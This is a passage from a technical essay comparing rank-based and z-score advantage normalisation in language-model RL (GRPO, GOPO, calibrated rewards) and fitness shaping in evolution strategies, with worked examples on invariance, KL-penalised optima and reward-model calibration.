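With GRPO's z-score, by contrast, the update in a large group follows the gradient of the policy's average score on the prompt, with that gradient divided by the standard deviation of the policy's scores.

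The quantile-improvement theorem does not carry over to GOPO. The theorem assumes truncation weights, a natural-gradient or maximum-likelihood step and an infinite population, while GOPO uses linear weights, an ordinary gradient and groups of eight. The missing guarantee is also more than a gap in the mathematics, because win rates between policies can be circular. Suppose three ways of answering produce these scores, each with probability one third:

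| Way of answering | Possible scores | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B in 5 of 9 pairings |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C in 5 of 9 pairings |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A in 5 of 9 pairings |

A policy could move from B to A, from A to C and from C back to B, beating its predecessor each time. Policies can cycle like this even when a single score puts all the answers in a consistent order. If the policy can adjust only how often it uses each of the three ways of answering, it is playing rock-paper-scissors against its own latest version, and exact rank updates along the natural gradient can cycle forever. All three ways of answering have an average score of 5, so an update based on the average score would favour none of these moves.

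### Ranking against a fixed reference

The comparison policy can stay fixed. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defines the win rate against the reference policy, and remarks that any other distribution could in principle be used instead. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) build a training method on the fixed comparison. They replace the reward with a "calibrated reward", the probability that an answer outscores a random answer to the same prompt from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. A policy's average calibrated reward equals its win rate over the reference policy, so standard training on calibrated rewards maximises that win rate minus the KL penalty.

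An answer's calibrated reward stays the same throughout training. The objective is therefore fixed, a rising win rate means that the policy has improved by the same standard, and the cycle of A, B and C cannot arise. Balashankar and colleagues also transform the calibrated reward to build other objectives. If no two answers tie, the calibrated reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, whatever the reward model, so a designer can choose a transformation without knowing the reward model's scale. For example, taking the logarithm recovers an existing objective that trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

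The fixed comparison barely separates good answers from bad ones once the policy has moved well beyond the reference. Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training has brought the policy to a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For the current policy, an answer that scores 2.5 is clearly weak and one that scores 3.5 is clearly strong, with quantiles of 0.16 and 0.84. Under the reference policy, their quantiles are 0.994 and 0.9998. On the scale of the rank advantage, the difference between them is 2.7 under the current policy and 0.02 under the reference. The smaller difference would also be hard to measure. With 100 reference answers to the prompt, there is a more than one-half chance that both answers would outscore all of them and so tie.

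Ranks against the current policy, by contrast, stay just as far apart throughout training, even when the order of the answers has become mostly noise. Evolution strategies need this property because a search may move far from its starting distribution, and nearly every candidate would then outscore all of the initial ones. A KL penalty is meant to keep a language model closer to its starting point, so a fixed comparison with the initial policy is more viable there.

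In either comparison, the reward model's scores determine the win rate. Balashankar and colleagues note that evaluations often use a different judge, as their own experiments do.

### When the average rank and the average score disagree

Suppose a safe answer always scores 1.0. A risky strategy scores 1.1 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. The risky strategy beats the safe answer in 60% of comparisons, but its average score is 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.34.

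If the policy takes the risk with probability p and ties count as half a win, a risky answer has an average quantile of 0.6(1 − p) + 0.5p and a safe one has 0.5(1 − p) + 0.4p. The difference is 0.1 for every p, which gives the risky strategy an average lead of 0.4 in rank advantage. Ranking therefore pushes the policy toward risk until it takes the risk every time, while its average score falls from 1.0 to −1.34. Ranking against a fixed reference policy has the same effect, because the quantile difference is still 0.1 for any mixture of safe and risky answers from that policy.

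The conflict arises only when the policy can't separate good outcomes from bad ones. If training could change the probability of each answer independently, at a rate proportional to the answer's advantage, answers that score 1.1 would become more common and those that score −5 less common. Ranking would then increase the share of answers above every score threshold, so the average score would rise too. A language model may be unable to separate the outcomes, for example when it has only partly learned a fact. It can hedge or give a date that is right on 60% of such prompts, but it can't distinguish those prompts from the rest.

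GRPO fails the same test. If the guess is either right or wrong for the whole prompt, each group contains only two different scores, and their z-scores depend only on which is higher and how many answers have each. A gap of 6 gives the same advantages as a gap of 0.1, so the z-score also favours the guess that wins on 60% of prompts. If the outcome varies between answers in a group, the result depends on how common risky answers are. One risky answer among seven safe ones gets a z-score of +2.65 when it succeeds and −2.65 when it fails, so on average the update favours it. When half of all answers are risky, most groups of eight contain at least one −5, and a risky answer's average z-score is about 0.5 below a safe one's. To favour the safe answer in all these cases, an update would have to keep score differences on the same scale across groups.

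Noise produces the same conflict in evolution strategies. Ollivier and colleagues model a noisy function as a deterministic function of two inputs, the candidate x and a random seed. The search can change its distribution over x, but the seed stays uniformly random. Ranking the observed values then maximises the average of w(q) over the seeds, and the candidate with the highest average w(q) may not have the best average fitness.

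Suppose an engineer is tuning a setting x, and a trial returns 1 + 0.1x with probability 0.6 and 1 − 6x with probability 0.4. At x = 1 these are the scores of the risky strategy. The average result is 1 − 2.34x, so the engineer should lower x. Suppose also that the search distribution has mean 5 and step size 1, so that practically every candidate is positive. The larger of any two candidates then scores higher 60% of the time, and a candidate larger than a share F of the distribution has an average quantile of 0.4 + 0.2F. The noise has narrowed the average quantiles to between 0.4 and 0.6, which illustrates the remark by Ollivier and colleagues that noise generally flattens the weights. But the average quantile still increases with x, so a search using centred ranks raises x and makes the average result worse.

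The selection scheme can reverse the direction in which the mean of x moves. With a large population and a learning rate of 1, keeping the best half of the candidates raises the mean by 0.30, because that half contains only lucky trials and the luckiest have the largest x. Keeping the best three quarters lowers it by 0.20, because the discarded quarter contains the worst failures, which also have the largest x. As the theorem predicts, each choice improves the quantile at its cut-off, because the median result improves as x grows and the lower quartile improves as x shrinks. Evenly spaced rank advantages target neither of these quantiles, but a designer who feared rare disasters more than mediocre answers could put more weight at the bottom of the ranking.

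An evolution strategy can also evaluate each candidate several times and rank the average fitness values. Two evaluations are enough in the original example. The average of two risky scores exceeds 1.0 only if both are 1.1, which happens 36% of the time, so the safe candidate now wins most comparisons. Averaging ranks instead of fitness values would not help. Ollivier and colleagues show that when the selection scheme is linear, averaging a candidate's quantile over the noise before applying the weights gives the same objective as ranking single noisy values.

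## Does ranking beat raw or standardised fitness in evolution strategies?

Few experiments isolate the effect of ranking, and their results are mixed. Centred ranks look like a sensible default for training small neural networks, but raw fitness has done better on at least one control task. Several influential papers recommend ranks without showing a comparison. Recent evolution strategies that train language models directly mostly use z-scores, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of z-scores and ranks on the same language-model task.

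In theory, z-scores have a small advantage over ranks when the function is well behaved. On the sphere model, a z-score measures how far a candidate lies toward the optimum, while a rank gives only the expected distance. For eight candidates and an ideal step size, Arnold's formula gives a gain per evaluation of 0.41 with z-scores and 0.37 with the best rank-based weights. For 30 candidates, the gain is 0.48 with z-scores and 0.45 with centred ranks. The case for ranks therefore depends on functions that are noisy or less regular than the sphere.

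### Recommendations without a comparison

Sun and colleagues warn that when fitness fluctuates wildly, extreme values distort the gradient, which can lead to premature convergence or numerical instability. They say that, empirically, rank-based functions work best "for various problems", but they give no figures, and every experiment in the paper uses the same rank-based function. Wierstra and colleagues remark that the exact utilities were not crucial, but this applies only to rank-based functions, so it can't show how much worse raw fitness or z-scores would have done.

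Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They ranked candidates by return, the total reward each collects in an episode, to remove the influence of outliers and to make the search less likely to fall into local optima early in training. The second reason is not among the classical three, and they give no measurements for either.

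Salimans and colleagues' results can't be credited to ranking alone, because their method has several other parts. It evaluates perturbations in mirrored pairs (a random displacement and its opposite), shrinks the network's weights slightly at each step, and updates them with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients. They single out the network's design as important for reliability, in particular a way of normalising its internal signals, and found evolution strategies brittle without such changes.

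### Augmented Random Search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, set out to simplify this method and dropped the ranks. Their algorithm, Augmented Random Search (ARS), updates the parameters θ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R} \sum_{k=1}^{b} \big(r_k^+ - r_k^-\big)\,\delta_k$$

Each δ is a random direction, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards after moving the parameters a short distance along δ and the same distance in the opposite direction. α is the learning rate, b is the number of directions, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the 2b rewards. Subtracting the mean from every reward would leave each difference r⁺ − r⁻ unchanged, so this is the z-score update for mirrored pairs.

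Dividing by σ_R keeps updates from growing too large as rewards become more variable, a problem Mania and colleagues measured on Humanoid, where a simulated human figure learns to walk. Once the figure walks well, a small change to its parameters can make it fall early, so the rewards vary far more than at the start. Without the division, the updates at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the beginning. Mania and colleagues concede that a well-tuned step-size schedule could probably achieve the same effect.

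They object that ranks, like Adam, change the direction of the update and so obscure what the algorithm optimises, whereas dividing by σ_R changes only the update's length. The quantile objective of Ollivier and colleagues partly answers this by identifying what a ranked update follows, but it doesn't cover the addition of Adam.

On four simulated walking and swimming tasks, ARS reached fixed reward thresholds in 5 to 23 times fewer simulator steps than Salimans and colleagues had reported. This comparison doesn't test ranks against z-scores, because the methods also differed in other ways. ARS trained linear policies, while Salimans and colleagues trained neural networks. ARS also didn't use Adam and, on three of the four tasks, normalised the policy's inputs and discarded the least promising directions. All four versions of ARS divide by σ_R, so the experiments don't isolate the effect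 of that division either.

Mania and colleagues also subtracted a bonus from the reward during training. Several of the tasks give this bonus for every moment that the figure stays upright, and with it ARS got stuck in a local optimum where policies stood still. Ranking alone would not have removed this obstacle, because standing still gets a higher return than falling early and therefore a higher rank. It would only have limited how much a fall counted.

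Two versions of ARS still use ranking, but only to select directions. They sort the directions by the better of each one's two rewards, keep the top b, and weight each of these by the difference between its two rewards. The table shows how many episodes the versions with normalised inputs needed to reach a reward threshold, averaged over three runs.

| Task | All directions | Top directions only |
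|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 427 | 427 |
| Hopper | 3,013 | 1,973 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,720 | 1,707 |
| Walker2d | 89,600 | 24,000 |
| Ant | 60,533 | 20,800 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | 142,600 |

Selection by rank cut the number of episodes by more than 30% on four of the six tasks, and by more than 70% on Walker2d. However, the version with selection could not have done worse, because Mania and colleagues chose the best settings for each version on the same three random seeds, and keeping all the directions was one of the settings available. Even so, the larger differences suggest that an algorithm can gain from using rank to choose which samples to keep and then weighting those samples by the magnitude of their fitness.

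### Direct comparisons

*NeuroEvoBench* (Lange, Tang and Tian, 2023), a benchmark of evolutionary methods for training neural networks, comes closest to a controlled test. The study varied only the fitness transformation in OpenAI-ES, the algorithm of Salimans and colleagues, and compared raw fitness, z-scores, centred ranks and rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. Centred ranks gave good results as a default, but raw fitness did better on Fetch, a simulated control task. Lange and colleagues conclude that the best transformation depends on the task. They plot the results without stating the size of the differences, and they ran each setting only three times, which is few for a method whose results vary from run to run.

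The design may also have narrowed the differences. Adam compensates for changes in the gradient's overall scale, so raw fitness suffers less under OpenAI-ES than it would with a fixed step size. But the benchmark's tuning runs for OpenAI-ES always used centred ranks, so the comparison favoured ranks if it took its learning rate from those runs.

The benchmark's main results are consistent with the choice mattering only moderately. OpenAI-ES always used ranks, while ARS could be tuned to use raw fitness, z-scores or ranks for each task. After tuning, no evolution strategy clearly won across the nine neural-network tasks.

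In *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022) compared more transformations on a much smaller problem. They used an evolution strategy to design a synthetic environment, a neural network that replaces the real task during an agent's training. To score a candidate network, they trained a new agent in it and measured the agent's average return on the real task. This fitness score is noisy because some agents learn better than others by chance.

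They tried eight transformations. Four of them are easy to compare on an invented population of four, in which the current network, before any perturbation, scores 100:

| Candidate's score | Linear | Rank | NES utility, rescaled | "All better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| 110 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| 90 | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | −0.52 | 0 |

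The linear transformation preserves the spacing of the scores. "All better", which has two versions that differ in scale, gives weight only to candidates that improve on the current network, in proportion to the improvement. The remaining transformations are the NES utilities without their negative part and two schemes that give weight only to the best candidate, one of them only if that candidate beats the current network.

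Ferreira and colleagues ran about 3,500 evaluations on a two-by-two grid world, varying the fitness transformation along with the step size and other settings. They counted how many iterations the strategy needed to find a network that taught agents the task. The results were noisy and no transformation failed completely, but "all better" seemed to do best. When they searched for good settings on larger problems, including the standard tasks CartPole and Acrobot, they also selected a version of it.

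This result is evidence against always discarding magnitudes, but it doesn't show that magnitudes caused the advantage, because "all better", unlike any of the purely rank-based schemes, also ignores every candidate that does worse than the current network. Comparing the linear and rank transformations is a cleaner test, but Ferreira and colleagues draw no conclusion about that pair. They also didn't include z-scores.

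Unlike centred ranks, their rank transformation also adds random drift, because its weights run from 0 to 1 and so on average push the parameters toward every candidate, good or bad. With their population of 16, the drift would reduce the gain on the sphere model to about 27% of what centred ranks achieve. Mirrored sampling removes the drift because the constant part of the weight cancels within each pair, but only some of the evaluations used it.

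### Evolution strategies on language-model weights

An evolution strategy can train a language model by making copies of it, called candidates, and adding random noise to each copy's weights. The algorithm scores every candidate on a set of prompts and moves the original weights toward those of the candidates that scored well.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) names two normalisations for this setting, ranking, as in Salimans and colleagues, and z-scores, as in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025). Qiu and colleagues trained models of up to eight billion parameters with a population of 30. They used z-scores to keep the reward scale consistent across iterations and tasks. They left out ranking, mirrored sampling, weight decay and Adam "to keep the algorithm simple", but suggest that adding them could improve results in future work.

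Qiu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with three billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning baseline reached 32.5%. The evolution strategy beat the baselines on all seven models with one set of hyperparameters, even though they tuned the baselines separately for each model. These results are strong evidence that z-scores are workable, but they provide little evidence about ranks, because no run used them and GRPO, one of the baselines, also standardises its rewards.

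*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) analyses the same kind of update:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\sigma}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Here N is the population size, typically 30, ε is the random noise of one candidate before scaling by σ, and Z is that candidate's z-score. The squares of the z-scores always sum to N, so an update typically changes each weight by about σ/(2√30), or 9% of σ, whatever the scale of the rewards. Centred ranks also have a fixed sum of squares, so a suitable learning rate would give them the same step length. Ackermann and Peluchetti say that both transformations control the size of updates and make it easier to choose a learning rate.

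*EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers both ranking and z-scores in one program. It uses an evolution strategy for pretraining, with the average log-probability of the correct next token as the fitness. By default, the population is 30 and the program uses z-scores, with ranking switched off. Liu and colleagues say that performance is sensitive to the choice of normalisation, among other things, but their ablations vary only the population size and the number of text samples per evaluation. They also say that rank shaping helps make the method more practical, but they give no result that shows its contribution. Ranking and z-scores could be compared by changing one setting in the program.

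Such a test would probably show only a small difference between ranks and z-scores. If the reward changes almost linearly over the range of the noise, the scores of the 30 candidates follow a normal distribution, and their z-scores correlate at about 0.97 with centred ranks. Random perturbations are almost at right angles in a space with billions of dimensions, so the two updates would point only about 14 degrees apart.

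Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, prove that the update becomes linear in this sense as the number of parameters d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. Because this result describes a limit, it doesn't show whether a particular model is in this regime. For a billion parameters, 1/√d is about 0.00003, well below the σ of 0.001 that Liu and colleagues use. If the reward is strongly curved at that distance, or if some perturbations break the model, ranks and z-scores could differ by more.

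Ranking is harder to implement when rewards are sparse, because many candidates can tie. The smallest Qwen model solved 0.1% of Countdown problems before training, so many of its 30 perturbed copies could have had the same score. Z-scores give tied candidates equal weights, but simply sorting the candidates gives them different weights in an arbitrary order, which adds noise to the update. Ollivier and colleagues avoid this by giving tied candidates the average of their weights.

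The return to z-scores seems to owe more to habit and simplicity than to evidence against ranks. Liu and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues adapted their reward computation from GRPO, where standardising was already normal. Work with z-scores does show that an evolution strategy can work well on a large model without ranks, at least when extreme fitness values are rare. Sarkar and colleagues report that this line of work collects hundreds of answers for each perturbed model. If the reward for a single answer has fixed limits, an average over hundreds of answers has the same limits and varies much less, so extreme fitness values are unlikely. By contrast, a robot's return can change by thousands when it falls over, and Salimans and colleagues adopted ranks to handle that kind of fitness.

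The scores in these experiments also come from exact calculations. A program can check a Countdown answer, and the log-probability of the next token directly measures how well the model predicts it. Neither involves a reward model, so the success of z-scores here doesn't show whether they would work well for reward-model scores.

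## Does invariance to monotone transformations carry over?

Only part of the invariance argument carries over to language models. An evolution strategy searches for a single best point, which doesn't move under a monotone transformation of the fitness. Training with a KL penalty optimizes toward a distribution over answers, which changes when the gaps between scores change. GRPO's z-scores already cancel shifts and changes of scale, so ranking adds protection only against nonlinear distortions.

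### The classical argument

The developers of CMA-ES illustrate the property with two functions to be minimised:

$$f(x) = \|x\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(x) = 3\,\|x\|^{0.2} - 100$$

Here ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. Because h = 3f^0.1 − 100 is a strictly increasing function of f, any two points have the same order under both. Given the same random numbers, CMA-ES therefore draws the same candidates and sorts them the same way on both functions. The step size and covariance matrix also match, because every parameter update uses only the ranking (Auger, 2015, *Numerical Optimization with CMA-ES*).

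A method that follows slopes would behave very differently on the two functions. At a distance of 1 from the minimum, the slope is 2 for f and 0.6 for h. At a distance of 0.001, it has fallen to 0.002 for f but risen to about 151 for h. With a suitable fixed learning rate, gradient descent converges on f, but on h it overshoots the minimum by more the closer it gets.

Auger presents invariance as a statement about generalisation. A good result on a test function is useful only if it holds for other problems, and usually only further experiments can show that it does. Invariance guarantees that it holds for a whole class of functions. When Auger compares optimisers on stretched bowls in 20 dimensions, one curve for CMA-ES covers every strictly increasing transformation of the bowl. BFGS and NEWUOA, which model the function's curvature, have to be tested again when the function becomes the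 fourth root of the bowl. Invariance guarantees only that performance is the same across the class, so a poor result generalises too.

Nothing is lost here because the user wants the point x, and f and h have their minimum at the same x. But the guarantee applies only to the number the algorithm ranks. Suppose higher is better, one candidate always returns 2, and another returns 0 or 3 with equal probability. The first has the better average, 2 against 1.5. If we cube every result before averaging, the second has the better average, 13.5 against 8. This exception is important in language-model training, which averages over answers and prompts.

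### What z-scores already remove

GRPO's z-scores stay the same under any shift or positive rescaling of a group's scores, even one that differs from prompt to prompt. The choice between GRPO and GOPO therefore matters only for nonlinear transformations.

The five answers from the first section show how much monotone transformations can matter. The table applies two of them, the exponential and the logistic function, to the scores before standardising them. The logistic function squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1.

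| Answer | Score r | Z-score of r | Z-score of e^r | Z-score of logistic(r) | Rank advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 2 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1 |
| C | 2.8 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.89 | −1.13 | −0.65 | −1 |
| E | 0.3 | −1.51 | −1.30 | −1.67 | −2 |

Exponentiating more than doubles A's lead over C, and the logistic function cuts it to about a third. Still, no z-score changes sign, and the basic pattern of three good answers and two bad ones remains. Switching to ranks changes the advantages more than either distortion does.

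Some arguments for ranks concern distortions that z-scores already handle. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) convert reward-model scores to evenly spaced ranks between 0 and 1, objecting that the scores are unbounded, vary widely in range and shift during training. But z-scores cancel shifts by subtracting the group mean, and changes of range by dividing by the standard deviation. The paper also mentions versions of GRPO that leave out the division. The objection is stronger against those versions, because the scale of the scores directly affects the update.

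### What a gap between two scores means

The scale of Bradley-Terry scores is not arbitrary if the model is correct, because the gap between two scores determines the odds of a preference. Doubling all the scores would change a predicted preference from 88% to 98%, and comparison data can show which is right.

Comparisons determine everything about the scores except their absolute level. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) give the equivalent fact in *Calibrated Preference Learning* for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of three or more items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that using a single score as a confidence level therefore requires an extra calibration step.

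Choi and colleagues stress that reward models learn comparisons rather than absolute quality, but this is no reason to prefer ranks to z-scores, because GRPO doesn't use the absolute level either. Their claim that the order of scores is more reliable than the gaps between them would support ranking, but they base it on how developers train reward models, not on a calibration measurement.

There are good reasons to suspect that the gaps are biased. Each training label records only which answer won. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the Bradley-Terry loss for treating all pairs alike, however much the two answers differ in quality. For a single comparison the loss is

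$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})}}$$

which keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4. Only disagreement among the labels stops the gap from growing. If 88% of annotators choose one answer and 12% the other, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2. But if each pair has just one label, the model has to infer the level of disagreement from similar pairs. A large network that memorises its labels instead will make the gaps too wide.

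Even a perfectly accurate Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently readers prefer one version to another, not how much better that version is. Fixing an obvious typo might win 95% of comparisons, while a much more valuable change to the argument wins 70% because readers disagree about it. The typo fix then gets a gap of 2.9 and the better argument a gap of 0.8. A designer who wants to reward large improvements more than small ones can't rely on these gaps, though ranks contain no information about the size of an improvement.

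### Evidence on calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted preferences match the actual frequencies. Among all pairs for which it predicts an 88% preference, the favoured answer should win 88% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) uses to compare reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. It sorts n predictions into M bins and averages the mismatch:

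$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\, \text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m \,\big|$$

If a bin's average prediction is 88% and the favoured answers win only 75% of the time, the mismatch is 13 percentage points, and a score gap of 2 should have been about 1.1. *RewardUQ*, which compares both accuracy and calibration, suggests that a reward model's size and the model it starts from affect performance most. It is therefore probably too broad to say that reward magnitudes are unreliable in general.

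Thies and colleagues tested reward models on a common benchmark and found that calibration correlates strongly, though not perfectly, with accuracy. Models that order answers correctly more often also tend to give more accurate score gaps. This is some evidence against the idea that order is reliable and magnitude is not, but it doesn't refute it. A correlation across models doesn't measure how large the errors are, so even the most accurate model could be badly overconfident.

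There is also evidence that the size of a margin predicts whether the order is correct. *CAMEL* (2026) measures a model's confidence in a preference judgement by the margin between log-probabilities. Across six base models and five datasets, accuracy rose with the margin, and errors clustered at small margins. These margins are not Bradley-Terry scores, so the result applies to ordinary reward models only by analogy. If it does apply, the order is least reliable when the margin is small, which is also when ranking enlarges the difference most.

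If the five answers' scores are calibrated, people prefer A to B 52% of the time, B to C 52%, C to D 86% and D to E 67%. Rank advantages are evenly spaced, so they separate A from B and B from C, which are nearly coin flips, as much as they separate C from D. Choi and colleagues' case for amplifying small differences holds only if the reward model orders A, B and C much more reliably than its own scores imply.

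Poor calibration would not automatically favour ranks, because calibration errors differ in kind:

- All gaps for a prompt may be too wide or too narrow by the same factor. Z-scores cancel this error, even if the factor varies between prompts.
- Gaps may be distorted unevenly, for instance if the model compresses differences among very good answers. Ranks are immune to this, and z-scores are not.
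- The order itself may be wrong. Neither method corrects this.

An expected calibration error mixes all three, and it can also hide errors that cancel out. Thies and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of days, when the true frequencies are 20% and 40%. Over all these days, the forecast looks perfect. Similarly, a reward model could be overconfident about summaries and underconfident about chat, and still pass an overall test. If the error on each task were a constant factor, z-scores would correct both. The case for ranks needs evidence of uneven distortion within prompts, which an overall calibration figure can't provide.

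Neither standardising nor ranking accounts for how certain the reward model is about each answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) objects that standardising treats every score in a group as equally reliable. Ranking does the same, because it uses only the order of the scores, however uncertain each one is.

A reliable order might also matter less than it seems. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites recent findings that a reward model's ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with the trained language model's performance. It attributes this partly to accuracy counting all ordering mistakes equally, although some are harmless or even helpful for policy-gradient training. Measures that weight mistakes by their harm usually correlate better, but the correlation can still be weak. Accuracy may better predict the results of a rank-based update, which responds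 only to order, but this would need a separate test.

### A monotone transformation moves the target

The classical argument relies on the optimum staying put. Under a KL penalty it doesn't. For one prompt, the objective from the first section can take the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(o)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

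where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of π* sum to 1. Z does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence on the right is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. The best policy therefore takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of its score divided by β. The size of the scores determines how far the best policy moves from the reference.

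Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability and β = 1:

| Scores | What changed | Probability of the better answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | — | 0.73 |
| 11 and 10 | Added 10 | 0.73 |
| 3 and 0 | Tripled | 0.95 |
| 2.72 and 1 | Exponentiated | 0.85 |

The order is the same in every row, but the target differs in three ways. Only adding a constant leaves the target unchanged, and the Bradley-Terry model leaves only such a constant undetermined. The value 0.73 means that at β = 1 the policy gives the better answer exactly as often as people prefer it.

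Tripling the scores has the same effect as dividing β by three. Designers usually choose β by experiment, which lets them undo a change of scale but not a nonlinear transformation. For example, if three answers start out equally likely and score 2, 1 and 0, the optimum at β = 1 gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so each answer is 2.7 times as likely as the next. Squaring the scores to 4, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities to 94%, 5% and 2%. Raising β to 3 restores the ratio of 2.7 between the first two answers, but the ratio between the second and third falls to 1.4.

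The classical argument applies again as β approaches zero, because the optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and monotone transformations don't change which answer that is. But designers add the penalty because they don't trust the reward model enough to optimise it that far.

Ranking replaces the score-dependent target with a fixed one. Suppose the policy can give only the same two answers, and tied answers in a group share the average of their rank advantages. The better answer then has an expected advantage exactly 2 higher than the worse one, however often the policy gives each. Ignoring clipping and the averaging over tokens, training settles at odds of e^(2/β) for the better answer. At β = 1, its probability is 0.88, whether the scores were 1 and 0, 3 and 0, or 0.01 and 0.

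GRPO also loses this information when a group contains only two different scores, because their z-scores don't depend on the size of the gap between them. With more than two different scores, z-scores keep the relative sizes of the gaps, which are part of what determines the shape of π*.

### Every prompt gets the same spread

The classical guarantee covers one monotone transformation of one function. Because GOPO ranks each prompt's answers separately, its advantages stay the same even if each prompt's scores undergo a different monotone transformation. This invariance is much broader, and it removes all information about which prompts matter most.

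Two prompts might each have eight answers, with scores that run from 0 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01 for the first prompt and from 0 to 7 in steps of 1 for the second. If the scores are calibrated, 52% of people would prefer the best answer to the worst for the first prompt, and 99.9% would for the second. GOPO gives both groups the same eight advantages, which range from +2 to −2 and have a standard deviation of 1.31.

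Z-scores also treat these two prompts identically, because a group's z-scores always have a standard deviation of 1 unless all the scores tie. The difference between the prompts remains only if the algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages on the narrow prompt are then a hundred times smaller than on the wide one.

| Advantage | Changes to one prompt's scores that leave it the same |
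|---|---|
| Score minus group mean | Adding a constant |
| Z-score (GRPO) | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
| Rank (GOPO) | Any monotone transformation |

The Bradley-Terry model alone justifies only the invariance in the top row. Justifying any further invariance also requires assuming that the size of the gaps between scores is untrustworthy.

If the policy could learn each prompt separately and had no KL penalty, the weight of a prompt would hardly matter. But all prompts share one set of network weights, and an update that improves the answers to one can make the answers to another worse. With equal spreads, a prompt whose answers are practically interchangeable can affect the update as much as one with a clear best answer. Equal spreads also change the balance between reward and penalty. In the two-answer example, the optimal probability of the better answer under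 the average-score objective is 0.73 when the score gap is 1 and 0.95 when it is 3. Under ranking, it is 0.88 in both cases. Ranking therefore moves the policy further from the reference policy when the gap is small and less far when it is large.

Choi and colleagues want small reward differences to count, and they contrast their method with training schemes that favour prompts whose rewards vary a lot. Counting small differences makes sense if the spread of scores mostly reflects quirks of the reward model, such as giving more extreme scores on some topics than on others. It also helps when a policy's answers to a prompt have become similar, because the remaining differences may still be worth learning. It makes less sense when eight answers are equally good, because ranking then gives the noise in their order the same influence as a real difference.

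### When only the order exists

Invariance fully justifies using ranks when there are no meaningful magnitudes to preserve. Busa-Fekete and colleagues studied such a case with simulated cancer patients. A policy sets the monthly dose of a drug for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and both a large tumour and high toxicity increase the risk of death. The original version of the task gives a reward of −60 if the patient dies, a number that is hard to justify.

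An order on treatment histories replaced the rewards. A patient who survives has a better history than one who dies, and the histories of two patients who die are incomparable. Between two survivors, one history is better if both its peak toxicity and its final tumour size are lower. If each is better on one measure, the histories are incomparable.

To compare two policies, the algorithm estimates the probability that a random history from one beats a random history from the other, counting incomparable pairs as half a win. It keeps sampling until it can tell with enough confidence which policies belong among the best, or until it reaches a sample limit. CMA-ES then uses this ranking as it would any other. In the experiments, it had seven candidates per iteration and kept the best three.

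An invented example shows what this avoids. Under policy A, 10% of patients die and the survivors' outcomes are worth 10. Under policy B, 2% die and the survivors' outcomes are worth 5. If a death counts as −60, the averages are 3.0 for A and 3.7 for B. If it counts as −20, they are 7.0 and 4.5. The order of the outcomes is the same in both versions, but the policy with the higher average changes. Pairwise comparison favours A about 90% of the time in both, as long as A's survivors do better on both measures. The result no longer depends on the arbitrary value assigned to a death, but the method also can't account for a death being far worse than a larger tumour.

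This limitation did no obvious harm in the simulations. On a version of the task with fewer deaths, the preference-based methods earned no more cumulative reward than constant or random doses, but they achieved better survival than every other method. Busa-Fekete and colleagues took this as a sign that the numerical reward did not capture the real objective.

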